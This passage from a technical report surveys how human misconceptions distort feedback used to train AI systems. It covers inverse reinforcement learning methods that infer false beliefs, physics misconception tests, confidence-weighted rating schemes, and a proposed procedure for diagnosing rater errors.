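Misconceptions about growth and accumulation rank as the most damaging, mainly because people seldom see the results of their mistakes in time to learn from them, and because the learner has a ready but wrong explanation for what people do. Misconceptions about delay affect choices more clearly than either, but people get better at handling delay.

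Mistaken beliefs about the AI's own abilities are the hardest to rank by damage, because nobody knows how common they are, but they could affect almost any kind of feedback. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that methods for learning from corrections have assumed people can accurately predict when a robot needs correcting. Someone who overrates the robot will leave its mistakes uncorrected, and the learner will treat the lack of correction as approval.

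### The case against this order

The table compares the harm from one instance of each error, without accounting for how often each error occurs in training data. Much robot data records fast physical tasks such as grasping, pouring and throwing. If an error about motion did a hundredth as much harm per instance as an error about growth but appeared in a thousand times as many recordings, it would do ten times as much harm in total. A robotics company should probably prioritize errors about motion, especially if it asks people to rate diagrams of planned movements. The case for this is weaker when the data comes from people steering the robot themselves, since people's actions often reflect a more accurate understanding of physics than their drawings do.

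The prevalence figures are also hard to compare. They come from business students sketching graphs, players running a simulated brewery and members of the public estimating interest, and many of the figures change when researchers reword the problem. The difference between the "high" rating for accumulation and the "medium" rating for motion may partly reflect how hard the questions were.

People also make many slow, high-stakes decisions with help. A saver may have a pension calculator, and a warehouse manager may have software that counts every case on order. Where such tools correct people's errors, a learner will see less of those errors in their behaviour.

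A deeper objection comes from the simulations by Chan and colleagues. If an error does most of its damage when the learner has no model of it, the errors hardest to model should rank first. Growth bias would rank lower, because a single number, $\alpha$, describes it fairly well, and a developer who estimated $\alpha$ for each saver could recover much of what the false belief had hidden. Beliefs about motion would rank higher, because they change with the wording, the picture and the kind of answer required, and nobody has one equation that covers them all.

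## Inferring false beliefs from behaviour

Ideally, a learner would infer both a person's errors and their reward from the same behaviour. But behaviour alone can't separate what people believe from what they want, so every method for doing this has to add an assumption.

### Five explanations for one routine

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns. One is the reward function $R$. The other is a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's good sense, biases and false beliefs. Even if the learner knows the person's policy $\pi$ perfectly, it can only look for pairs that satisfy

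$$p(R) = \pi$$

Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because a planner could produce $\pi$ whatever the reward. Take the valve theorist, who turns the dial up to 28 in a cold room and back down once the room is warm. At least five explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| The room at 20 degrees | Sensibly, but believing the valve theory |
| To perform exactly this routine | Takes whichever action is most rewarding right now |
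| Nothing | Performs the routine whatever the reward |
| To avoid exactly this routine | Takes whichever action is least rewarding right now |
| The room at any temperature except 20 degrees | Believes the valve theory and aims for the worst result |

Watching the same person in more houses may not help, because each explanation can be adjusted to fit whatever they do there. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the learner does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the largest possible loss.

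Scientists often deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to produce the routine, so none can be much shorter than a description of the routine. The three explanations in the middle of the table come close to this minimum, because a programmer who already has the routine needs only a line or two to add "score 1 for following it and 0 otherwise". The explanation at the bottom is the true one with two signs reversed, so it is about as simple as the truth but gets the person's wishes exactly backwards.

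Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is longer than the three in the middle. It has to record how strongly each bias affects each decision, and people differ over which decisions count as mistakes. The result also depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is a single character.

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes every day, and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they are likely to go wrong, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and suggest that a learner needs some too.

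### What remains when people choose sensibly

Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, point out that the impossibility result depends on leaving the planner unconstrained. If the learner assumes that people choose sensibly given their beliefs, and lets only the reward and the believed dynamics vary, it can rule out that a person wants nothing or is aiming for the worst result. It still can't rule out that the person simply enjoys turning the dial, and different combinations of beliefs and wants can still explain the same behaviour.

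The label printer shows the trade-off. The worker taps it 95% of the time, and each tap deducts 1 point for effort. With $\beta = 1.5$, the choice rule gives

$$\widehat{\Delta P}\times V = \frac{1}{1.5}\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} + 1 \approx 3$$

where $\widehat{\Delta P}$ is how much the worker thinks a tap raises the chance of a successful start, and $V$ is what a start is worth to the worker. The taps reveal only the product. The worker may value a start at 10 points and think a tap adds 30 percentage points, or value it at 5 and think a tap adds 60. If the learner finds out either number some other way, it can calculate the other.

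Gong and Zhang acknowledge that many solutions remain possible and that having to learn the believed dynamics as well as the reward makes the problem worse.

### Assuming something about the mistake

One option is to give the learner a list of possible errors. Armstrong and Mindermann report that Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman did this for short-sighted planning and for hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that makes people change their minds as a reward gets close. The three used Bayesian inference to estimate a person's biases and preferences together. The second learner in the thermostat example works the same way, with the valve theory on its list. But such a learner can't find a misconception that its developer never thought of.

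Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, instead treat the believed dynamics as an unknown with no fixed list. Their learner has to estimate three things: the reward, the person's beliefs $\hat T$ and the true dynamics $T$. In simplified notation, the probability of seeing someone in state $s$ take action $a$ and end up in state $s'$ is

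$$\pi_{R,\hat T}(a\mid s)\;\times\; T(s'\mid s,a)$$

The demonstrator's action depends on their reward and beliefs, while the outcome depends on the true dynamics. The learner adjusts its estimates of all three to make the recorded demonstrations as probable as possible. Recorded outcomes can therefore correct its estimate of the dynamics, but the formula gives it no way to tell the reward apart from the beliefs.

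Herman and colleagues mainly aimed to learn more from a few demonstrations. Suppose a walker in a hurry always goes around a frozen pond. A learner that trusts the walker can infer that the ice is thin without seeing anyone fall through. But if the walker is wrong about the ice, the learner will be wrong too. The formula allows the walker's beliefs to differ from the truth. However, later researchers note that Herman and colleagues kept the two equal in their experiments, so those experiments did not test whether the method can detect a false belief.

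A neural network could also learn the planner itself. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tested this with simulated people who had various biases, some with random slips added. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version in which the network starts close to noisy rationality and then adapts to fit someone systematically irrational. This starting point steers the learner away from absurd explanations, such as a person who aims for the worst result. But it could also steer the learner away from the truth if a misconception makes someone's behaviour very different from noisy rationality.

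The researchers measured how much of the maximum true reward a perfect planner would earn by following the inferred reward. They also moved the walls and checked whether the learner could still predict the simulated person's actions, since an explanation can fit old behaviour well and still fail in a new setting.

### Using tasks with known goals

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, break the trade-off by telling the learner the reward for some tasks. Their method has three steps:

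1. People attempt several tasks whose goals the learner knows, and the learner records which action they take in each state.
2. The learner finds the believed dynamics that would make those actions sensible.
3. The learner uses these beliefs to interpret the same people's actions when it doesn't know their goal.

The second step is the difficult one. To learn the true dynamics, an algorithm can look at what happened after each action. To learn the believed dynamics, it needs to know what the person *expected* to happen, which no recording contains. It has to work backwards from the choices, using the *soft Bellman equation*. For task $i$, with known reward $R_i$,

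$$Q_i(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \hat T(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big], \qquad V_i(s)=\ln\sum_a e^{Q_i(s,a)}$$

This is the value calculation from the start of the report, except that $V$ is a "soft" maximum. If two actions are worth 2 and 0, for example, the soft maximum is 2.13. People then choose each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i(s,a)}$, which is noisy rationality with $\beta=1$.

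Each task has its own $Q_i$, because the goals differ, but all the tasks share one $\hat T$. The algorithm adjusts them together to make this total as small as possible:

$$-\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)} \ln \pi_i(a\mid s) \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\sum_i\sum_{s,a}\delta_i(s,a)^2$$

The first part shrinks as the recorded actions become more probable. In the second part, $\delta_i$ is the gap between the two sides of the soft Bellman equation, and $\rho$ sets the weight given to these gaps. Without the second part, the algorithm could choose any values that fitted the actions, whether or not they followed from the believed dynamics.

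In the printer example, a developer who knows that a start is worth 10 points can infer that the worker thinks a tap adds 30 percentage points. If the worker then taps for only 35% of test pages, the learner can correctly calculate that a test page is worth about 2 points.

A single task isn't enough when the learner has to infer a whole set of beliefs. If it sees someone steer towards only one landing site, it could conclude that the person thinks every action leads straight there, a belief that would make any action sensible. If the same person also steers towards eight other sites, that belief can't explain their behaviour, because one action can't lead straight to nine different places. Reddy and colleagues tried a second safeguard, in which the learner assumes that people expect only outcomes that some available action could really produce. The learner could then infer that a person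 confuses the left and right buttons, but not that they expect to teleport.

### Scrambled buttons and a moon landing

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people in a 7-by-7 grid who were wrong about which button moved them in which direction. The learner's estimate of their beliefs improved as it saw more tasks. The estimate was much better when people confused the buttons in the same way everywhere than when the confusion varied from square to square.

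In another simulation, a person steering a moving point believed that it had no inertia. The point therefore swung back and forth past its target or left the screen, and the learner correctly inferred the person's false belief.

The researchers then used the grid again to infer unknown rewards. A standard learner that assumed the demonstrator's beliefs were correct failed, but one that used the beliefs recovered from known tasks inferred the rewards accurately. A version of Herman and colleagues' method that estimated rewards and beliefs at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first.

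Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, with nine possible landing sites. The researchers searched for the game physics under which the players' actions would have made the most sense. Game speed mattered most of the seven parameters they could vary, which included engine power. The best fit was a slower game than the real one, with weaker forces. This agrees with the videos, in which players often crashed as though they had underestimated gravity.

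Whenever a player pressed a button, the software used the fitted beliefs to work out where the player expected the lander to go, then chose the action that would actually bring it closest to that point. With this help, players landed successfully much more often and crashed much less (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

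The players also seem to have shared the error. The software for each player used beliefs fitted to earlier players' games, and when the researchers later fitted beliefs to the player's own unassisted games, they got the same result. But the search was coarse, so it could have missed small differences between players.

The study can't show that the players held a false belief. They may have known how fast the lander fell but reacted too slowly to control it. Such players would also do better in a slower game, so the method would still attribute to them a belief that the game was slower. The players took 18 actions a minute without help and 84 with it, which is consistent with either explanation. Reddy and colleagues similarly suggest that people may know the real dynamics but lack the mental resources to plan with them.

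The researchers also tested reward inference only in simulation, so the players' results are not direct evidence about it. The method assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same from known tasks to unknown ones. Students who caught a ball well often drew its path badly, so beliefs fitted to their catching would misrepresent their answers about diagrams. The assumption also fails for optimists, who think an outcome is more likely because they want it. Their believed dynamics change with their goals, so no single $\hat T$ fits all their tasks.

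### When the inferred preference is the opposite of the true one

Sometimes the learner doesn't know the person's goal on any task. Gong and Zhang give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for skipping the living room, even though it was right to do so. The learner has to infer from such ratings both what the owner wants and what the owner thinks the robot can do.

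Gong and Zhang assume that people imagine how the robot should behave, given their own wishes and beliefs, and rate its actual behaviour by how well it matches. For a recording of $n$ actions, the expected rating is

$$\gamma_{\max}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\hat\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ is the top rating and $\hat\pi$ is the imagined policy. If the top rating is 10 and the person would have expected the robot's two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the expected rating is $10\times\sqrt{0.36}$, or 6. The learner starts with assumptions about which rewards and beliefs are likely, then looks for a combination that explains the ratings. Those starting assumptions take the place of Reddy and colleagues' known goals, and if they are badly wrong, more ratings may not correct them.

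In one simulation, people believed that the robot's "up" command moved it down and that its "down" command moved it up. Someone who wanted the robot at the top of the grid would then rate "down" commands highly. A learner that has a correct model of the commands, and assumes the person does too, will infer that the person wants the robot at the bottom. Both methods that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred reward functions that favoured the opposite direction from the true one.

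| Method | Distance from the true reward | Distance from the person's true beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and Zhang's | 12.2 | 0.06 |
| Version of Herman and colleagues' | 16.4 | 0.38 |
| Gong and Zhang's, assuming correct beliefs | 26.7 | 0.56 |
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 23.3 | 0.56 |

Gong and Zhang found a similar reversal with real people. Participants rated seven recordings of a robot fetching coffee. The robot could use an umbrella to stay dry in the rain, but doing so might make it spill the coffee. Half the participants saw a humanoid robot and half saw a wheeled one. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill, but participants expected it to spill more (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). They also said they cared more about keeping the humanoid dry (3.67 against 2.83).

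The joint method correctly inferred that people cared more about keeping the humanoid dry, whereas the version that assumed correct beliefs inferred the opposite. A likely reason is that people rated the humanoid poorly for going out in the rain without an umbrella even though they expected an umbrella to cause spills, which implies that they cared a lot about keeping it dry. If a learner assumes that people know the humanoid rarely spills, the umbrella has almost no drawback, so a preference for using one is only weak evidence of how much they care about dryness.

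Only 12 people in each group of the study gave valid responses, and the difference in expected spills was barely significant (p = 0.047). Each "true" preference was the average answer to one question. The researchers also decided how often each robot spilled, so the participants' belief was false only in an invented world. The study shows that a false belief can reverse an inferred preference, but not how often this happens.

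Someone writing a reward function by hand also has to predict what the agent will do with it. *Handling Reward Misspecification in the Presence of Expectation Mismatch* (Sreedharan and Mechergui, 2024) therefore uses people's beliefs about an AI agent to define when the agent's objective is wrong.

### People who leave details out

People may also plan as though something were false even when they don't believe it is false. Keeping every detail in mind takes effort, so they often use a simplified picture that leaves some out. In *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, Rane, Ho and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who would rather get coffee at a bakery than at a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only by walking through a building, which is unlocked. If Alice doesn't notice that the building is open, she goes to the restaurant,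 and a standard learner infers that she prefers the restaurant.

Rane and colleagues simulated this with three mazes. The walker could reach their preferred goal by an ordinary route in one maze, but only through small gaps in the walls in the other two. A walker who overlooked the gaps went to the preferred goal once and to the other goal twice.

Suppose walkers reach their intended goal 20 times in 21. A standard learner, which assumes the walker noticed the gaps, must treat either one visit or two visits as slips. One slip is 20 times as likely as two, so the learner assigns 95% probability to the wrong preference. A joint learner starts with equal odds that the walker noticed or overlooked the gaps. A walker who prefers the first goal but overlooked the gaps would make these visits without any slips, so this learner assigns 91% probability to the right preference. Rane and colleagues'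 simulations showed the same pattern, in which the standard learner was confident in the wrong preference and the joint learner inferred the right one.

Psychologists such as Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum had already modelled people as inferring others' beliefs and desires together. Rane and colleagues showed their mazes to 100 people and asked what each walker preferred and whether the walker had realised that the gaps were passable. In the difficult case, 70% inferred the right preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Participants' answers correlated more closely with the joint learner's (0.97) than with the standard learner's (0.76), although each correlation rests on only four cases.

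However, the instructions told participants that some walkers might overlook the gaps, and that everyone would go to their favourite goal if it seemed reachable. These are normative assumptions of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. The experiment shows that people can use such assumptions well, but it doesn't show that they would have come up with the right ones themselves.

Simplified planning is a problem for methods that infer people's beliefs from practice tasks, because people may simplify less when more is at stake. Someone who forgets a short cut on the way to get coffee may remember it when they are late for a train. A learner that inferred their beliefs from the coffee trips would then be wrong about the train trip. In a preprint of the same paper, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) also acknowledge that they knew in advance which detail people might overlook. In real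 life, people might overlook any of countless details. For example, a person may not apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible, and a learner should not take this as a lack of interest.

### Raters who misjudge what the AI did

The methods so far deal with false beliefs about what an action will do, but raters can also be wrong about what an AI has already done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball when it was only in front of it, and so they rewarded the wrong behaviour. With an accurate model of what the raters believed they saw, the learner could have attributed their approval to grasping.

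Lang and Forré describe behaviour by its *features*, which are the properties that people care about. The true value of some behaviour $\xi$, and the rating a person gives after seeing an observation $o$ of it, are

$$G(\xi)=\sum_k \lambda_k(\xi)\,w_k, \qquad \text{rating}(o)=\sum_k \hat\lambda_k(o)\,w_k$$

where $w_k$ is how much the person likes feature $k$, $\lambda_k$ is how strongly the feature is really present, and $\hat\lambda_k$ is how strongly the person believes it is. The learner knows the ratings and both sets of feature strengths, and has to find the $w_k$.

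In a simplified version of one of their examples, with invented ratings, a person rates three computer programs:

| Program | Rater thinks it works | Rater thinks it is simple | Rater thinks it has a security hole | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 4 |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | 5 |
| C | Yes | No | Yes | −1 |

Program A has a security hole that the rater missed. The learner can infer from the ratings of A and B that a working program is worth 4 points and simplicity is worth 1. But it learns nothing about security holes, so even a reward function that gives extra points for them would fit these ratings. The rater noticed the hole in program C and took off 5 points, so the learner can now infer the penalty and correct the rating of A from 4 to its true value, 4 − 5 = −1.

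Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible behaviour can be built by adding, subtracting and scaling the sets of features that raters *believed* they saw. Raters can therefore make many mistakes, as long as they sometimes notice each kind of problem. If they never notice security holes, for example, no number of ratings will reveal how much the raters dislike them.

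Knowledge about what people want can sometimes make up for limited data. In another example, the learner infers a child's taste for four features of stories from ratings of only three stories. It can do this because it assumes that the child's liking for scary stories is exactly opposite to their liking for moral lessons.

The main difficulty is knowing what raters believe. In the table, the learner had to know that the rater missed the hole in A and spotted the one in C. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by showing that a more general model of the rater's beliefs also works if it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own.

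They leave open what happens when the model is only approximately right. Zolnouri and Cayci answer a similar question about a different error, the one in the learner's own estimates of a hidden state. Their proof needs only a limit on how inaccurate those estimates are, so it applies to more than one way of producing them. With a similar result for raters' beliefs, developers would know how closely they need to model their raters.

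Lang and Forré also propose a way to build such a model but have not tested it. The features would come from the internal activity of a large AI model, where earlier research has found that many human concepts have a simple linear form. To represent the rater's beliefs, a developer could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version that might have blind spots similar to the rater's.

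Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal, because a model that gives the answers a person would give may still represent the truth internally. Using an earlier version has another weakness when raters hold misconceptions. That version might miss a subtle bug that people also miss, but there is no particular reason for it to represent the valve theory as true.

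## Finding misconceptions by testing people, and acting on them

A developer who can talk to raters and demonstrators can ask what they believe instead of inferring it from behaviour alone. Teachers are in a similar position. A pupil's wrong answer may come from a false belief, a gap in knowledge or a slip, and each needs a different lesson. Education researchers have therefore spent decades building tests to tell them apart.

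### Wrong answers that point to a belief

*Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) introduced the best known of these tests. Each question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, most of which are what somebody with a particular false belief would choose. For example, one question asks which of two metal balls of different weights will land first, and one wrong answer matches the belief that heavy objects fall faster. The paper lists 28 misconceptions and the answers that suggest each one.

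This design helps separate false beliefs from ignorance. Someone who knows nothing and guesses will get about 20% right. *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (Hake, 1998) points out that someone with firm false beliefs can do worse, because the wrong answers attract them. A developer could apply the same check to raters. If a group scores well below chance on some kind of question, either the question is misleading or the raters share a false belief.

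A single answer is weak evidence, though. Hestenes and colleagues warn against giving much weight to individual questions, since people who understand the physics sometimes slip, and people who don't sometimes pick the right answer. In *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues (2011) tested 100 students at a Montreal college twice within a week, with no lessons on mechanics in between. Total scores correlated at 0.89, yet 31% of individual answers changed. Students repeated a correct answer 82% of the time, but repeated the same wrong answer only 57% of the time.

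Suppose every wrong answer came either from a firm believer, who always repeats it, or from a guesser, who repeats it one time in five. A repeat rate of 57% would then mean that believers gave about 46% of the wrong answers. This model is only approximate, because it predicts that students would move from a wrong answer to the right one 11% of the time, and they did so 19% of the time. Still, a developer who treats every wrong answer as a misconception will often be mistaken. Asking the same question again a few days later is an easy way to avoid some of those mistakes.

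Physicists also disagree about what the total score measures. Huffman and Heller found that answers to different questions were only loosely related, and concluded that the test doesn't measure a single concept. Halloun and Hestenes replied that students with an incomplete idea of force have no reason to answer consistently. Lasry and colleagues found that scores on different halves of the test agreed closely, which suggests that the total measures one thing, but their analysis can't show what that is. Either way, the total is of limited use for interpreting ratings because it doesn't show which false belief lies behind a particular rating.

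In *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory*, Wells, Henderson and colleagues (2019) looked for wrong answers that the same students tended to choose together, using more than 4,500 sets of answers from before a physics course and more than 4,700 from after it. These wrong answers formed small groups, mostly pairs and threes, rather than the large group expected if students held one general theory of force. After the course, around 40% of students still chose the answers that fit the belief that the largest force determines how an object moves.

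Small groups fit the view that people assemble their answers from fragments, though Wells and colleagues say their method can't distinguish this view from its rivals. Some of the groups came from linked questions, not misconceptions. Students who got the first question wrong gave an answer to the second that followed correctly from their first answer.

Some questions also seem to measure something besides belief. In earlier work on the same data, Traxler and colleagues found five questions that were substantially harder for women than for men of equal overall ability. These include questions about a bowling ball falling from an aeroplane and a rocket drifting sideways, both problems that psychologists often use. Wells and colleagues found that differences in misconceptions didn't explain the gap.

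The questions may not work equally well in every country either. In *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents*, Naylor, Tahir and colleagues (2026) compared 4,750 students in the United States with 1,016 at the University of Johannesburg. They found large differences between the two groups on 14 of the 30 questions, even after adjusting for three broad skills, such as reading graphs. They attribute these differences to how students reason about force, but because they adjusted for only those three skills, language or schooling could also have contributed. A developer who recruits raters in several countries should therefore test the questions in each one.

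### Diagnosing a belief from actions

Multiple-choice tests find only the beliefs that people can recognise in words or drawings. Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners’ knowledge from observed actions*, developed a method that works from what people do. It requires a task whose goal the observer knows, such as a game level that everyone is trying to win. The observer also needs a list of possible believed dynamics, $\hat T$, with an estimate of how common each one is. Noisy rationality gives the probability that someone with each belief would have taken the recorded actions, and Bayes' rule does the rest:

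$$P(\hat T \mid a_{1:n}, s_{1:n}) \;\propto\; P(\hat T)\,\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid s_i, \hat T, R)$$

Because the reward $R$ is known, the method can't explain a mistake as an unusual preference.

In the thermostat example, when the learner didn't know the person's goal, its probability that the person wanted 20 degrees stayed at 73%, however many evenings it watched. Suppose the developer instead asks the person to bring a cold room to 20 degrees, and the person sets the dial to 28. If 30% of people hold the valve theory, this raises the probability that the person holds it from 30% to 90%, and a second such evening raises it to 99%.

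Rafferty and colleagues tested the method on 25 people learning to fly a simulated spaceship with buttons. Each button usually moved the ship in one direction or moved it at random. People could experiment with the buttons, and at six points they had to enter a flight plan, a series of presses to take the ship to a given place. They also recorded in a menu what they thought each button did. The beliefs that the method rated most probable matched these stated beliefs in 73% of the flight plans. When someone's actions fitted several beliefs equally well, the method tended to give those beliefs similar probabilities.

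In a second test, 127 students played a game about cell biology, in which a microbe needs enough mitochondria and chloroplasts to survive but wastes resources if it has too many. The method inferred what numbers each student thought were ideal, and these inferred beliefs predicted the students' scores on a later test of general knowledge of cell biology. This evidence is less direct because the later test did not measure what each student believed about the game.

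The three researchers published a longer article on the method in 2015. Rafferty's dissertation, *Applying Probabilistic Models for Knowledge Diagnosis and Educational Game Design*, reports that the method was about as accurate as human observers. Some of the 27% that did not match may therefore come from actions that nobody could have interpreted with certainty.

The spaceship was an easy case in some ways. A button's direction is simple enough for people to report accurately, and the researchers knew every belief a person could reasonably hold about it. With a real machine, the person's actual belief may be missing from the researchers' list, and the method will then pick the nearest wrong one.

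### Why confidence is a poor guide

People often can't tell how well they understand something, so asking them how sure they are is simpler than testing them but less reliable. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain step by step how some of them work. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil named this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth* and found it was stronger for devices than for facts or procedures.

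Self-ratings can also mislead in the other direction. Kempton's interviewee Bill called himself ignorant about thermostats, so a questionnaire would have recorded him as having no firm belief.

Even sincere confidence doesn't reliably indicate truth. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, asked people to choose between two answers and say how confident they were. People were more confident in answers that most others also chose, whether or not those answers were right. Koriat then put participants into imaginary pairs and took the more confident partner's answer. This worked well on questions that most people got right, but did worse than relying on individuals on questions that most people got wrong. Koriat explains this by proposing that people draw on much the same considerations. If most of these point to one answer, most people will choose it and feel sure of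 it.

This is a problem for some ideas under consideration at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. To reduce systematic human error, the *Cognitive Science* page of its research agenda suggests studying whether developers could improve training by giving more weight to confident ratings and pooling the weighted ratings of several people.

Suppose 60% of raters share a misconception and are 80% sure of the wrong answer, while the others are 70% sure of the right one. A standard way to combine independent judgements gives each rater a weight of

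$$w = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

where $c$ is the rater's confidence. Raters with the misconception get a weight of 1.39 and the others get 0.85, so the wrong answer's share of the total rises from 60% to 71%. Weighting by confidence has made the error worse.

UK AISI also suggests giving less weight to poorly calibrated raters, such as those who are right only half the time when they say they are 80% sure. This is more promising, but it depends on which questions the developer uses to measure calibration. A valve theorist may be well calibrated on geography but not on heating, so the test should include questions that people with a known misconception would get wrong.

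Another proposal is to let raters discuss a question before they answer. Physics teaching offers some support for this, since discussion with classmates was common in the more successful courses in Hake's survey. But those classes also had an instructor who knew the answer. If most raters share a misconception, they could instead talk a well-informed rater out of the right answer.

### A procedure for a feedback project

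Suppose a company wants people to rate the robot arm that tosses parts into a bin, and suspects that some of them believe dropped objects always fall straight down.

The company can start by pausing the video as the arm lets go and asking each rater to mark where the part will land. If the marks scatter in all directions, the raters are probably careless or unsure, but if most marks fall short, the raters may share a false belief. If 20 raters were equally likely to mark too short or too far, 15 or more would mark too short only about 2% of the time. Poor depth perception can also cause a one-sided error, as in the pendulum experiments, so the pattern doesn't prove that raters hold a false belief. The company should also collect predictions separately from ratings, because asking raters where parts will land could change how they judge.

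It can then add tasks with known goals. Raters might move a bin to catch the part, or steer the arm and release the part over a fixed bin. Every rater wants the part to land in the bin, so consistent misses must come from a false belief or a lack of skill.

The company can also use these tasks to compare people's demonstrations with their ratings. If someone releases parts at the right moment when steering but gives high ratings to plans that would miss, the ratings probably reflect a false belief rather than a preference.

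The last step is to choose questions that would get different answers depending on whether the rater has a false belief or a preference. A rater who favours plans where the arm stops above the bin may think a part released from a moving arm would miss, or may like the arm to move calmly. The company could show this rater two complete clips, one with a toss and one with a vertical drop, with the part landing safely in the bin in both. Someone with the false belief would no longer have a reason to prefer the drop, but someone who likes calm movement still would.

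A learner can find such questions automatically by calculating how much information each one is likely to provide:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \sum_h P(h)\,H(\text{answer}\mid h)$$

Here $h$ is each possible explanation, and $H$ is uncertainty in bits. For the thermostat learner stuck at 73%, seeing the person set the dial in another cold room has an expected gain of zero. Seeing what the person does once the room reaches 20 degrees has an expected gain of 0.60 bits, out of the 0.84 bits needed to settle the question.

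Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, used this calculation to address inattention. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but pay little attention to its distance from people. Their method identifies which aspects of the task the demonstrations covered poorly, discards what the robot had inferred about them, and asks the person to compare movements that differ in those aspects. In simulation, it did up to 30.8% better than a standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, it also improved the inferred rewards, and telling people which aspect to focus on improved them further. A misconception would be harder to correct, because a rater who looks closely at the moment of release may still expect the part to fall straight down.

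Rafferty's dissertation uses a similar calculation to design educational games. The best designs provided up to twice as much information as an uninformed design.

| Step | Where researchers have tried it | What they have yet to test |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for predictions before outcomes | Physics tests, and the slip ratings in the cliff-walking trial | Whether it finds misconceptions among working raters |
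| Include tasks with known goals | The spaceship game and Lunar Lander | Whether the beliefs it finds also explain ratings |
| Compare demonstrations with ratings | The pendulum study, which compared catching with drawing | Whether the comparison improves a learned reward |
| Choose questions that separate belief from preference | Robot tasks, for aspects that people had neglected | Whether it works for real misconceptions |

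Researchers don't seem to have carried out all four steps in one project. The gap is widest for language models. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a 2026 workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, points out that researchers have rarely applied what psychologists know about biased judgement to people's evaluations of open-ended text.

### Correcting people, or what they see

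Once a developer has found a misconception, an obvious response is to teach the person. Hake collected test results from 62 physics courses with 6,542 students and measured each course by its *normalised gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the class achieved:

$$g = \frac{\text{final average} - \text{initial average}}{100 - \text{initial average}}$$

A class that goes from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5. The 14 traditional courses, which relied mainly on lectures, had an average gain of 0.23. The 48 courses in which students worked actively and got immediate feedback from classmates or instructors averaged 0.48. No course reached 0.7.

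Hake acknowledges that teachers with good results were more likely to submit them, so the survey probably overstates what an average interactive course achieves. Students were also not randomly assigned to courses. Yet even this favourable selection of courses achieved only about half of the possible improvement. A page of instructions for raters is much more like a lecture than a semester of guided discussion.

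A teaching method that works for its inventor may fail for others. Malcolm Wells, who co-wrote the Force Concept Inventory, had developed a method that raised his regular class's score from 28% to 64%. Eighteen Arizona teachers then spent six weeks learning it. The following year, only a couple of them got significantly better results than before, and Hestenes and colleagues reluctantly concluded that there was no overall improvement.

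Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, in *Using Inverse Planning for Personalized Feedback*, tested whether teaching algebra works better when it focuses on each person's own errors. Their software estimated how well adults had mastered several skills from how they solved equations. Some people then got a lesson on their weakest skill, and others got a lesson on a skill chosen at random. Among the 164 people who finished, the average score rose from 12.4 to 16.6 out of 24, but the targeted lessons did no better than the random ones.

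The targeted lessons did seem to help the 51% of people who had mastered some skills but not others. These people improved by 5.3 problems with a targeted lesson and by 3.0 with a random one. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers set a slightly higher standard for mastery. The experiment also had no group without lessons, so some of the overall improvement may have come from practice.

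Another response is to change what people see. When Larrick and Soll replaced miles per gallon with gallons per 100 miles, far more people chose the better option, without any teaching. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2020), in *Assisted Perception*, automated this kind of help. Their software estimates the true situation and predicts what the person will conclude from each possible display. It then shows the display that should bring the person's conclusion closest to its own estimate. Twelve people performed better with it on four tasks. In Lunar Lander, for example, the software learned to exaggerate the lander's tilt indicator.

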